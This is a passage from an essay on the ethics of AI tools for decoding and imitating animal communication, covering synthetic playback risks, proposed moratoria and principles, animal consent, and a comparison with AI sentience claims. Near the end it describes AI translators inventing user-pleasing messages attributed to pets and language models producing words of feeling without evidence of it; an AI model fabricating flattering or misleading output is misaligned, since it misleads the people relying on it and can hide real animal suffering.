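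As an example of what could go wrong, Raskin described a false song spreading among humpbacks. The males in a population sing much the same song and pick up changes from one another. Raskin said that if a synthetic whale started singing before anyone knew what the song meant, it might disturb a "wisdom tradition" or create "a whale QAnon".

A small number of singers can change what thousands of whales sing. Michael Noad and colleagues described a case in *Cultural revolution in whale songs* (2000). A few males off eastern Australia began singing the song of the west coast population, and within about two years the whole eastern population had switched to it. Later researchers tracked songs spreading from Australia across the South Pacific.

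It is unclear whether that would hurt them. Humpbacks regularly drop old songs, and nobody has shown that the eastern whales were worse off with the western one. A synthetic song might be just another passing change. It would matter more if females found the song unattractive, and researchers don't know enough about how females use song to rule that out. Sperm whales may be at greater risk because different groups use different codas, seemingly to recognise their own kind.

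Bakker saw one "saving grace" in the possibility that the AI might not be very good. Animals might find its imitations boring, or notice that no living member of their species was making them, and keep away. That protection would weaken as the models improved.

### What playback has done to wild animals

Most evidence that playback harms animals comes from ordinary recordings. Mongabay reports that researchers played elephants the call of a dead relative. The family called and searched for the dead elephant, and its daughter kept calling for days. This was a single incident with no comparison group, but the elephants' response is hard to interpret as anything other than distress. The playback was harmful because it was accurate, and a crude imitation might not have upset the daughter. A model that could generate new calls in a dead elephant's voice might do more harm.

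Controlled experiments on birds have found that recorded sounds can affect them after the playback ends. In *Female Eavesdropping on Male Song Contests in Songbirds* (2002), Daniel Mennill and colleagues used loudspeakers to simulate rivals on male chickadees' territories. After short sessions with an aggressive simulated rival, high-ranking males were more likely to have chicks in their nests fathered by other males, apparently because their mates had overheard them losing the contests. In *Perceived Predation Risk Reduces the Number of Offspring Songbirds Produce per Year* (2011), Liana Zanette and colleagues protected song sparrows' nests from real predators and played predator sounds nearby throughout a breeding season. Those sparrows produced 40% fewer young than sparrows that heard harmless sounds.

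Zanette's team deliberately frightened the birds for months, so we can't use the 40% figure to predict the effect of a few friendly calls. Mennill's result is more worrying for two-way communication. The sessions were brief and used the species' own signals, and only paternity tests could reveal the damage. A researcher who watched a chickadee calm down afterwards could easily have concluded that the session had done no harm.

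The same power can help animals. Bakker was excited about playing the sounds of healthy coral reefs to degraded ones, as a kind of "music therapy", because fish and even coral larvae move towards them. Timothy Gordon and colleagues tested this on fish in *Acoustic enrichment can enhance fish community development on degraded coral reef habitat* (2019). They built small patches of dead coral rubble on the Great Barrier Reef and played healthy reef sounds at some of them for 40 days. Those patches attracted about twice as many fish as the silent ones. More fish could help a reef to recover, but the sounds also misled the fish about where they were going to live. If the reef didn't recover, the fish would have been drawn to a poor habitat, much as a hunter's lure draws animals into danger.

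### A moratorium or thresholds

Bakker and Raskin agreed on most of these dangers, but in 2023 they disagreed about how to respond. Bakker wanted a moratorium, an agreed halt to the research, until there were ethical frameworks, general rules for AI, and updates to wildlife treaties, starting with the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species. Geneticists had paused work at times and treated human cloning as off limits, and Bakker thought researchers in this field could also agree on "no-go areas" while other technical work went on.

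Raskin thought there were thresholds at which research should stop, but did not say what they were. In the meantime, Raskin wanted norms, reviews by ethics boards and "a kind of Geneva convention for cross-species communication". Raskin supported carrying on because people were "mutilating the tree of life", and thought the ecological crisis made even projects with a small chance of success worth trying. Tools built while working towards decoding, such as software that picks out one animal's call from noise, were already useful to conservation biologists. Raskin also hoped for a change in outlook like the one that followed the first pictures of Earth from space, which Raskin credited with helping to bring about America's Environmental Protection Agency and clean air laws.

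The argument that the tools are useful doesn't rebut Bakker, who also wanted microphones and sorting software used in conservation and called them cheap and minimally invasive. A moratorium on sending synthetic signals to animals would still allow these tools. It would prevent the spectacle of a conversation, which Raskin needs to bring about the change in outlook. That benefit is speculative, while some of the harms have already appeared in experiments with much simpler equipment.

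Bakker's proposed halt to synthetic signals also has a gap. It would do little about poaching, the danger Bakker raised most often, because poachers can find animals just by listening. The trade convention would not fill that gap, because it controls what crosses borders and barely covers how people catch animals or use loudspeakers on tour boats. A narrower halt seems easier to defend. It would cover only synthetic calls of unknown meaning sent to wild animals that learn from one another, which includes humpbacks and sperm whales but not captive finches. Raskin might even accept that threshold. Bakker died in 2023, and the field has not adopted any moratorium.

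### Research rules since 2023

Project CETI has instead written principles for nonhuman animal communication technologies (NACTs). In November 2024, CETI and New York University's More-Than-Human Life (MOTH) Program, directed by César Rodríguez-Garavito, brought scientists and lawyers together for a day to discuss a draft, according to CETI's *Legal & Ethical Principles for NACTs*. The draft had 18 principles. The final version, called PEPP, has 12, under the headings Prepare, Engage, Prevent and Protect. MOTH published it in November 2025 with the report *Listening to Our Animal Kin*, according to the MOTH Program's *Technology & Ecology*.

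Preparing means sound scientific design and oversight before anyone deploys a tool. Engaging means consulting widely, including with Indigenous people who have long relationships with the animals. Prevention requires whoever introduces a risk to justify it, and protection centres on the animals' autonomy and best interests. Bioneers' *Listening Is Not Neutral* sums up the approach as "guardrails, not brakes", and the report does not call for a halt. The draft was closer to Bakker's position than that slogan suggests. It told researchers to refrain wherever a tool threatened serious or irreversible harm, and its drafters accepted that this might rule out some tools altogether. A strict reading would probably forbid playing an untested synthetic song in the open sea.

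PEPP is voluntary, and CETI, one of the groups behind it, is a leading laboratory in the field it is meant to restrain. CETI's David Gruber told Mongabay that shared standards now would make enforceable international guidelines feasible later. MOTH and CETI point out that many human rights standards also began as non-binding principles. Some did, but many other declarations never became binding. *Building the Future of Interspecies Communication* reports that the network Interspecies Internet has held an online workshop on PEPP with its researchers.

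Raskin's own group, the Earth Species Project, has described its aims inconsistently. A-Z Animals' *What Are Animals Saying?* quotes Brewer, speaking for the project, as saying that it decodes animal communication "Not to have two-way communication with animals". Yet the Earth Species Project's *Using AI to Listen to All of Earth's Species* calls recent advances "tremendously exciting" because they could make two-way communication possible. The two statements can be reconciled if conversation is a research method and not the goal, which is roughly what Raskin said in 2023. But the purpose of playing a call to a finch does not change what the finch hears.

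Kohlsdorf, Herzing and Starner (2026) rule out playing sounds linked to aggression back to dolphins, because doing so might start fights within a pod or drive animals out of it. In *Interpreting Dolphin Vocal Sequences via Multiple Sequence Alignment*, they borrowed a method for lining up stretches of DNA to find patterns that recur across recordings of dolphins. These patterns include the synchronised bursts of clicks that dolphins make during aggression. The researchers describe their approach as "listener-first" and want strict protocols before any two-way exchange, though they think one could eventually help to warn dolphins of hazards.

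This is a good rule because anyone can tell whether a researcher has broken it. The debate about speaking before understanding tends to miss that the team won't play these sounds because it has some idea what they mean. But the rule applies only to the team that wrote it, and another group with a loudspeaker and a recording of a dolphin fight could ignore it.

OpenGlobalRights goes too far in saying that no laws or principles govern these technologies beyond the animal-care committees at research institutions. Bans on electronic bird calls apply to hunters whether or not a computer composed the call. A tour boat that called whales away from their food in American waters would probably violate the Marine Mammal Protection Act's ban on harassment. Scientists generally need a permit to play sounds to whales there.

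The protection is still patchy. American animal-care rules for laboratories mostly concern vertebrates, and Landgraf's team, working in Germany, reported that it needed no permission except a lease on a farmer's field. In a survey described in the Earth Species Project's *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication*, 85% of respondents wanted strict rules on how companies that profit from animals use the technology. So far, no binding rule deals specifically with AI-generated animal signals. No research code covers a tourist with a calling app, who may be breaking no law unless the animal that answers is from a protected species.

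## Whether animals can consent, and whether a translation would speak for them

In the interview with Warner, César Rodríguez-Garavito asked, "Are animals giving their consent to being recorded?" In the literal sense they are not, because nobody has asked them. It is harder to say whether researchers need an animal's agreement before they start, and what behavior would count as agreement.

### Consent and refusal

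Johnson (2023), in *A New Strategy for Animal Research*, sets out the terms that research ethics uses for people. Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part after hearing what the research involves, and they can withdraw it at any time. Assent is a willingness to take part based on some understanding, such as a child might have after watching a demonstration. Acquiescence is cooperating without objecting. Dissent is an objection, in words or behaviour, and requires no understanding of the research. Johnson's example of dissent is laboratory mice that learn to back into a corner so that nobody can get them out of the cage.

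The obvious reason animals can't give informed consent is that nobody can explain the research to them, and a good enough translator might one day change that. But in *Interspecies Justice*, the philosophers Pepper and Healey argue that animals can't consent because they cannot form and communicate intentions about rights and duties. Consent changes what other people may do, and whoever gives it must intend that change. A patient who consents to surgery, for example, releases the surgeon from a duty not to cut. If Pepper and Healey are right, a whale that understood everything about hydrophones still couldn't consent to their use. Alcantara and Andrews expect translation to show that animals live in communities with norms, but this wouldn't show that animals can consent, because a community can have norms without any practice of waiving them.

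Asking an animal for permission to experiment would itself be an experiment, because people would have to address the animal and might not know quite what they were saying. Leonie Bossert, an ethicist at the University of Vienna, doubts in Wild Animal Initiative's *AI is learning to talk to wild animals* (2025) that they would understand it fully.

Pepper and Healey therefore turn to assent and dissent, and they give dissent great force. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however much good the operation would do. The refusal rules out the medical benefits as a reason to go ahead, rather than merely weighing against them. In their view, an animal has the same authority over decisions that it is competent to make and has a strong enough interest in making for itself. Competence varies from one decision to the next. Esther, a house pig in their paper, may not be competent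 to decide about a vaccination, but she knows whether she wants someone to groom her.

Other writers reach a similar rule with less philosophy. Fenton (2014), in *Can a Chimp Say “No”?*, borrows from the ethics of research on children. Kantin and Wendler (2015), in *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?*, point out that an animal's welfare can be a reason to respect its preferences, whatever one thinks of its agency. Johnson adds that frightened animals produce bad data, which gives a reason even to researchers who care about neither welfare nor agency. Stress changes rodents' hormone levels and dulls their response to pain. Likewise, if researchers recorded whales trying to get away from a boat, most of the calls they catalogued would be about the boat.

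Janssens (2024), in *What Would Miffy Do?*, makes the best case against relying on refusal. Many animals resist going to the vet, even for treatment that will save their lives. A chimpanzee might happily do a task for treats without knowing the experimenters will kill it afterwards to study its brain. Nor can an animal choose to put up with something for the sake of others if it doesn't know they would benefit. Janssens would have well-informed humans consent on the animal's behalf, ideally combining knowledge of the individual and the species, while still watching for assent and dissent. Janssens admits that human proxies are unreliable. In one study of elderly patients, almost a third of the proxies who believed the patient would refuse still gave consent.

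The vet example is a poor guide to playback because a vet acts for the animal's benefit. A parent may override a child's objection to a study that offers treatment the child can't get elsewhere, but researchers don't play calls to a whale to treat it. When the benefit goes to science, or to whales in general, researchers usually lose only an afternoon by respecting a refusal. The chimpanzee example supports more caution, since the animal's cooperation would not have justified the experiment. It seems reasonable that an animal's refusal should normally end a study that isn't for its own benefit, and that its cooperation is not enough to justify starting one.

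The animal must also be able to refuse. Trainers can teach macaques to present an arm for a blood sample. This spares the macaques stress but, as Johnson notes, may also hide a problem that resistance would have revealed. Researchers at Emory University scanned the brains of unrestrained dogs that could leave the scanner when they liked. Whales can leave too, but they may have to swim a long way to stop hearing an underwater loudspeaker.

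### Recording without contact

An animal can refuse only what it notices, and a whale may never notice that a hydrophone is recording it. Pepper's *Glass Panels and Peepholes* argues that the recording could still wrong the whale. On this account, privacy matters to people because it lets them control how they present themselves, and so what kinds of relationships they have. Many animals have the same interest, and people can violate it without the animal finding out.

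Some animals control what others learn about them. Aliza le Roux and colleagues (2013) studied wild geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, in *Evidence for tactical concealment in a wild primate*. When a female mated with a male other than her group's leader, the pair were quieter than usual and tended to mate when the leader was some distance away. But they were hiding from another gelada, who might attack them. It is less clear that a gelada, let alone a whale, has any stake in how it appears to a biologist recording it.

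A recording of sounds that nobody understands reveals little. If researchers learned to read sperm whale codas, they could also read decades of stored ones, including any that revealed where a group feeds or nurses its young. The whales would then have reason to care who held the archive. This worry is mainly about what people do with the recordings, and it seems stronger than the worry about listening itself.

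Pepper, in *Why it's Wrong to Spy on Animals*, condemns covert watching for fun or education but accepts that it may be permissible where it is necessary to protect animals' lives and health. Microphones that help ships steer around whales would meet that condition, but most wildlife documentaries would not. Klein Käfer, Mills and Nagai (2026), in *Introduction*, part of a special issue on animal privacy, recall that the naturalist David Attenborough suggested in 2016 that zoos consider replacing glass panels with peepholes. A peephole spares a gorilla the sight of a crowd, but on Pepper's account it might be worse in one respect, because the gorilla can no longer tell when someone is looking.

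Avoiding disturbance to animals can also increase surveillance of them. In Emergence Magazine's *The Ethics of Listening to Whales*, Rodríguez-Garavito admits to being "very queasy about speaking back to whales", partly because attempts to contact isolated Indigenous peoples have ended badly. Scientific reviewers tend to ask for playback, but Rodríguez-Garavito would prefer to translate from recordings alone, if that proves possible. That would take a great many recordings, so anyone who dislikes playback has a reason to accept more recording.

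### What Twain refused

In the same conversation, Rebecca Giggs, who wrote a book about whales, asks what would happen if researchers translated a message as "Go away". Something similar may already have happened in Alaska to the team that played a call to the humpback known as Twain.

On 18 August 2021, McCowan and colleagues recorded a "whup", which biologists think is a contact call, from a scattered group of nine humpback whales that included Twain, a female at least 38 years old. The next day they played the recording through an underwater speaker 38 times in 20 minutes. Twain stayed about 100 metres from the boat and called 36 times. The SETI Institute announced that she had responded to each playback, but according to the paper she did not answer the first three.

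At first the whale, Twain, tended to match the speaker's timing, waiting about ten seconds if the team waited ten. Then Twain gave three wheezy, forced blows, which in humpbacks indicate excitement or agitation, and matched the timing much less often. Finally Twain turned away and left, calling a few more times after the speaker had stopped.

The observers who recorded the blows did not know the playback plan, so they are unlikely to have read agitation into the whale's breathing because of what they had heard. The two people running the speaker could not see how the whale was behaving at the surface. These precautions make the evidence more credible, but they also meant that the people who could have stopped the sound could not see the warning signs. A future team could keep the precautions and give one observer a switch to turn off the sound.

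It is harder to say what Twain was refusing. McCowan and colleagues suggest that the whale may have become frustrated or lost interest because the researchers could vary only the timing of the call. They also think the recording may have been of Twain herself or a companion. If it was a companion, Twain may have come to find a whale she knew and left when she didn't find one. In that case, she neither agreed to a conversation with humans by staying for 20 minutes nor refused one by leaving, because she didn't know humans were offering one.

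A false voice therefore undermines an animal's consent more than its refusal. Whatever Twain thought the sound was, she left it, and people on deck could see that without a translator. A translation might have told them why, which would help them plan the next experiment, but they didn't need one to end this experiment. It is more honest to use signals that don't impersonate anyone, so that an animal isn't misled about what it is answering. According to Wild Animal Initiative, Dolphin Whispers, a project that studies dolphins' reactions to digital whistles, uses whistles that the dolphins are meant to recognise as artificial.

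### Refusals that people already hear

The Alaskan team lost nothing when Twain swam away. Some animal advocates ask whether people would accept a "non-human no" on farms, in zoos and at home, where they would have more to lose.

Software can already detect something like a refusal from farm animals. Elodie Briefer and colleagues (2022) collected 7,414 calls from 411 pigs in situations ranging from suckling to slaughter, and trained a neural network to tell from a call whether the situation was good or bad. It was right about 92% of the time. Farmers could use such a system to find pigs in trouble, but they have little reason to use it on pigs entering a slaughterhouse. Pet owners are a more promising market, so animals facing slaughter, whose refusals matter most, may be the last to get a translator.

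Zoos could let animals refuse visitors without a translation. An elephant could learn to pull a lever that closed the viewing window, though the zoo might then sell fewer tickets. Megan Owen and colleagues (2005) tested a milder version with two giant pandas in *Enclosure choice and well-being in giant pandas*. The pandas showed fewer signs of agitation and had lower levels of a stress hormone in their urine when they were free to leave the exhibit for rooms out of public view.

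Companion animals can answer simple questions if people teach them how. For *Horses can learn to use symbols to communicate their preferences* (2016), Cecilie Mejdell and colleagues trained 23 horses to touch one of three boards, meaning "blanket on", "blanket off" or "no change". The horses tended to ask for a blanket in cold, wet weather and to have it taken off in fine weather. Both sides understood this small, artificial code, and the trainers did what the horses asked. This modest two-way communication gave the horses some control over their lives. An owner may still have to overrule a pet, for example when it needs to see the vet. But if a dog would rather stay with the person who looked after it during the holidays, its owner can't so easily claim to be taking it home for its own good.

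### Whose words they would be

A translator that produced sentences could help animals less than the three boards. Faunalytics' *The Ethics Of Using AI To Talk To Animals* summarises a 2025 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, which warns that phrases such as "I'm sad" are people's words, not the animals' own. The paper also predicts that people will keep the power to choose which translations to believe. They could then dismiss an animal's demand for freedom as a translation error.

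The words a pet translator displays come from its designers. BowLingual, a Japanese gadget that went on sale in 2002, sorted a dog's barks into six emotional categories and displayed a matching phrase. Choosing among six categories conveys at most $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, of information about the bark. Anything more in the sentence came from the phrase book. Gizmodo's *AI Is Deciphering Animal Speech* describes a patent application by the Chinese company Baidu for a more advanced system that would infer a cat's emotional state and turn it into a message in human language. That system could use much better evidence than a bark, but turning "anxious" into a sentence would still add words that the cat had not supplied.

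A language model would add them more convincingly. If it knew the owner's name and that the owner had just come home, it could write a touching welcome and attribute it to a cat that was asleep. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who works on animal sentience, raised this danger in the Guardian in July 2025, pointing out that AI often makes up answers that please the user. Owners who leave a dog alone for long periods want to hear that it doesn't mind, and an app could tell them so while the dog suffered from separation anxiety.

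People have mistaken an interpreter's words for another person's before. In facilitated communication, a helper supported a non-speaking autistic person's hand at a keyboard, and fluent messages appeared. Douglas Wheeler and colleagues (1993) tested the method by showing the helper and the autistic person pictures that were sometimes different. When the pictures differed, the typed answers never named what the autistic person had seen. The helpers had been writing the messages without realising it.

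Researchers could run the same test on an animal translator. They could tell the software that a dog was at the vet's when it was at home eating dinner, and see whether the translation depended on the dog or on the false information. They could also give it another dog's barks, or a recording of traffic. A translator that failed would be worse than none, because an owner might trust it over the dog's own behavior, such as hiding under a table.

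### The comparison with AI sentience

Chatbots raise the same problem. Birch and Kristin Andrews compared chatbots with animals in an Aeon essay, *What Has Feelings?* (2023), after a Google engineer became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. A language model learns from human writing, including a great deal about pain, loneliness and fear of death, so it can produce the words people take as signs of feeling whether or not it feels anything. Birch calls this the gaming problem, though the model need not intend to deceive anyone. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *AI systems could become conscious. What if they hate their lives?* (2025) brought the wider question of AI welfare to general readers.

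A translator built on a language model would also have the gaming problem. If the same kind of model composed the sentence "I am suffering" for a chatbot and for a cat's app, it would be weak evidence in both cases. Apart from its words, a chatbot offers little of the evidence that people use to judge whether another creature can feel. But people could still judge the cat by its nervous system, which is much like ours, the evolutionary history it shares with us, and behaviour that nobody trained it to copy from human books.

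That evidence can be quite detailed, and it doesn't depend on anything the animals say or have learned from human descriptions of pain. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel (2009) gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells and found that the crabs were more likely to leave a shell if it was a type they liked less. They seemed to be weighing the shock against the value of the shell, which a simple reflex would not do. Robyn Crook (2021) found that octopuses avoided a place where they had received an injection of acid and came to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic for it. The anaesthetic also stopped the nerve activity the injection had caused.

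In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, including Birch, gave language models a verbal version of the crabs' dilemma. They asked the models to score as many points as possible, but told them that the highest-scoring choice came with pain. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. The researchers did not conclude that the models were sentient. A model can learn from text that people avoid severe pain, so its choice is much weaker evidence of sentience than a crab's.

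This doesn't prove that AI systems feel nothing. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that people should give some consideration to any being with a realistic chance of mattering morally, and he applies this to both insects and AI systems. Sebo, Andrews and Birch launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in 2024, which says there is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. One can accept Sebo's principle for both animals and AI systems and still think the evidence of consciousness is far stronger for crabs than for chatbots.

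In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models had welfare to protect. In tests, the models had shown what the company called apparent distress. Like the open scanner at Emory, this is an easy precaution to take without settling what the subject feels. But a model's exit differs as evidence from Twain's, because nobody had trained Twain to swim away, while Anthropic's training may completely explain the model's decision to leave.
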